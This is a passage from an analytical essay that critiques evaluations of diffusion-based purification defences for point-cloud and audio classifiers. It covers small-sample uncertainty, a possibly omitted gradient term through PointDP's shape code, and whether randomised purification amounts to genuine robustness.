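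Nattack, a black-box attack, also beat the adjoint attack on three classifiers, by 4.8 points on DGCNN, despite the randomness in PointDP's scores. Sun and colleagues nevertheless call the adjoint attack the strongest and the black-box attacks much less effective. In the same paper, they use better results from black-box attacks as proof that adversarial training relies on gradient obfuscation, though the gap there was far larger, at 62 points on DGCNN.

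DGCNN's nearest-neighbour layers may explain why Nattack beat the adjoint attack on that model. But Nattack also beat it on PointNet, which has no such layers, by 1.9 points under L-infinity and 4.0 under L2. This suggests the purifier is a source of bad gradients, but the differences are small.

They are also uncertain because Sun and colleagues ran the adaptive and black-box attacks on only 128 objects. At an accuracy of about 77%, the margin of error is roughly seven points either way. DGCNN's 4.8 points correspond to about six objects, which could be chance. The AdvPC gap on PointNet is harder to dismiss, especially under L2. The table of adaptive results has another AdvPC row with almost the same figures for PointNet, but Sun and colleagues don't specify that attack's target.

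None of the six adaptive accuracies in the adjoint column is possible for a single run on 128 objects. PointNet's figure is 77.1%, but 98 correct answers would give 76.6% and 99 would give 77.3%. The numbers may be averages over several runs, which would reduce the effect of the purifier's randomness but not the uncertainty from the small sample.

### The route through the shape code

PointDP's published attack formula may also leave out part of the gradient. The attacked cloud $x'$ affects the result in two ways: through the noised cloud $x_{t^*}$ and through the shape code $z = e(x')$, which the encoder $e$ computes before any noise is added. The full gradient of the classifier's error $L$ is therefore

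$$\nabla_{x'} L = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t^*}} + \left(\frac{\partial e}{\partial x'}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}.$$

Sun and colleagues' formula computes only $\partial L/\partial x_{t^*}$. If their code does the same, the attack omits the second term, much as earlier attacks on image purifiers omitted the gradient through the guidance.

The separate attack on the shape code is probably the row marked "PGD", though the paper's table doesn't label it clearly. In that row, accuracy under L2 was between 82.5% and 87.8%, close to the accuracy on unattacked objects. However, moving the code far from its clean value doesn't necessarily make the classifier fail, and attacking through both routes together could do more harm than using either one alone.

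The independent re-run of PointDP by Gülşen and colleagues doesn't settle any of this, because they attacked only the classifier.

### Is randomness a legitimate defence?

Sun and colleagues admit that PointDP relies on gradient obfuscation, as they say almost all purification methods do. They argue that this is acceptable "as long as the obfuscation is sophisticated enough". They think the many random steps of a diffusion model are too hard for EOT and BPDA to model, so the measured accuracy reflects real robustness. They add that a stronger future attack could still break the defence.

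Part of this argument is sound, because a defender may fairly keep the next draw of noise secret. If $a(x')$ stays high for every input within the budget, the system is robust, even if it would not be with fixed noise.

But hard-to-follow gradients only show that a particular attack failed to find the input where $a(x')$ is lowest, not that $a(x')$ is high. To find that input, the attacker only needs to average over enough draws of the noise, not predict it. Kassis and colleagues used up to 128 runs per attack step on CIFAR-10, and made this up to 41 times faster by running them in parallel and stopping at the first success. PointDP's ten steps also add much less randomness than DiffPure's 100, and DiffPure's randomness did not protect it.

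You also can't tell from accuracy on a single run how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. AudioPure's 84% could mean that 84% of attacked clips always get the right label and the rest never do, so trying again is useless. Or it could mean that every clip has an 84% chance of getting the right label on each attempt, so only $0.84^{10}$, or 17%, would be labelled correctly all ten times. The difference matters more for a spam filter, which usually can't stop a sender from trying again, than for a login system that can lock an account after a few failures.

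Kassis and colleagues propose that defenders purify each input several times and take the most common label. This raised DiffPure's accuracy from 17.19% to 39.45% under the same attack, but took ten times as much computation. On a consumer graphics card, ten AudioPure runs in sequence would take about ten seconds for a one-second command.

Kassis and colleagues also suggest that future purifiers could follow a private random process that attackers can't inspect, as long as the designers avoid gradient masking. Sun and colleagues hoped for something similar from PointDP, but PointDP keeps only the noise secret.
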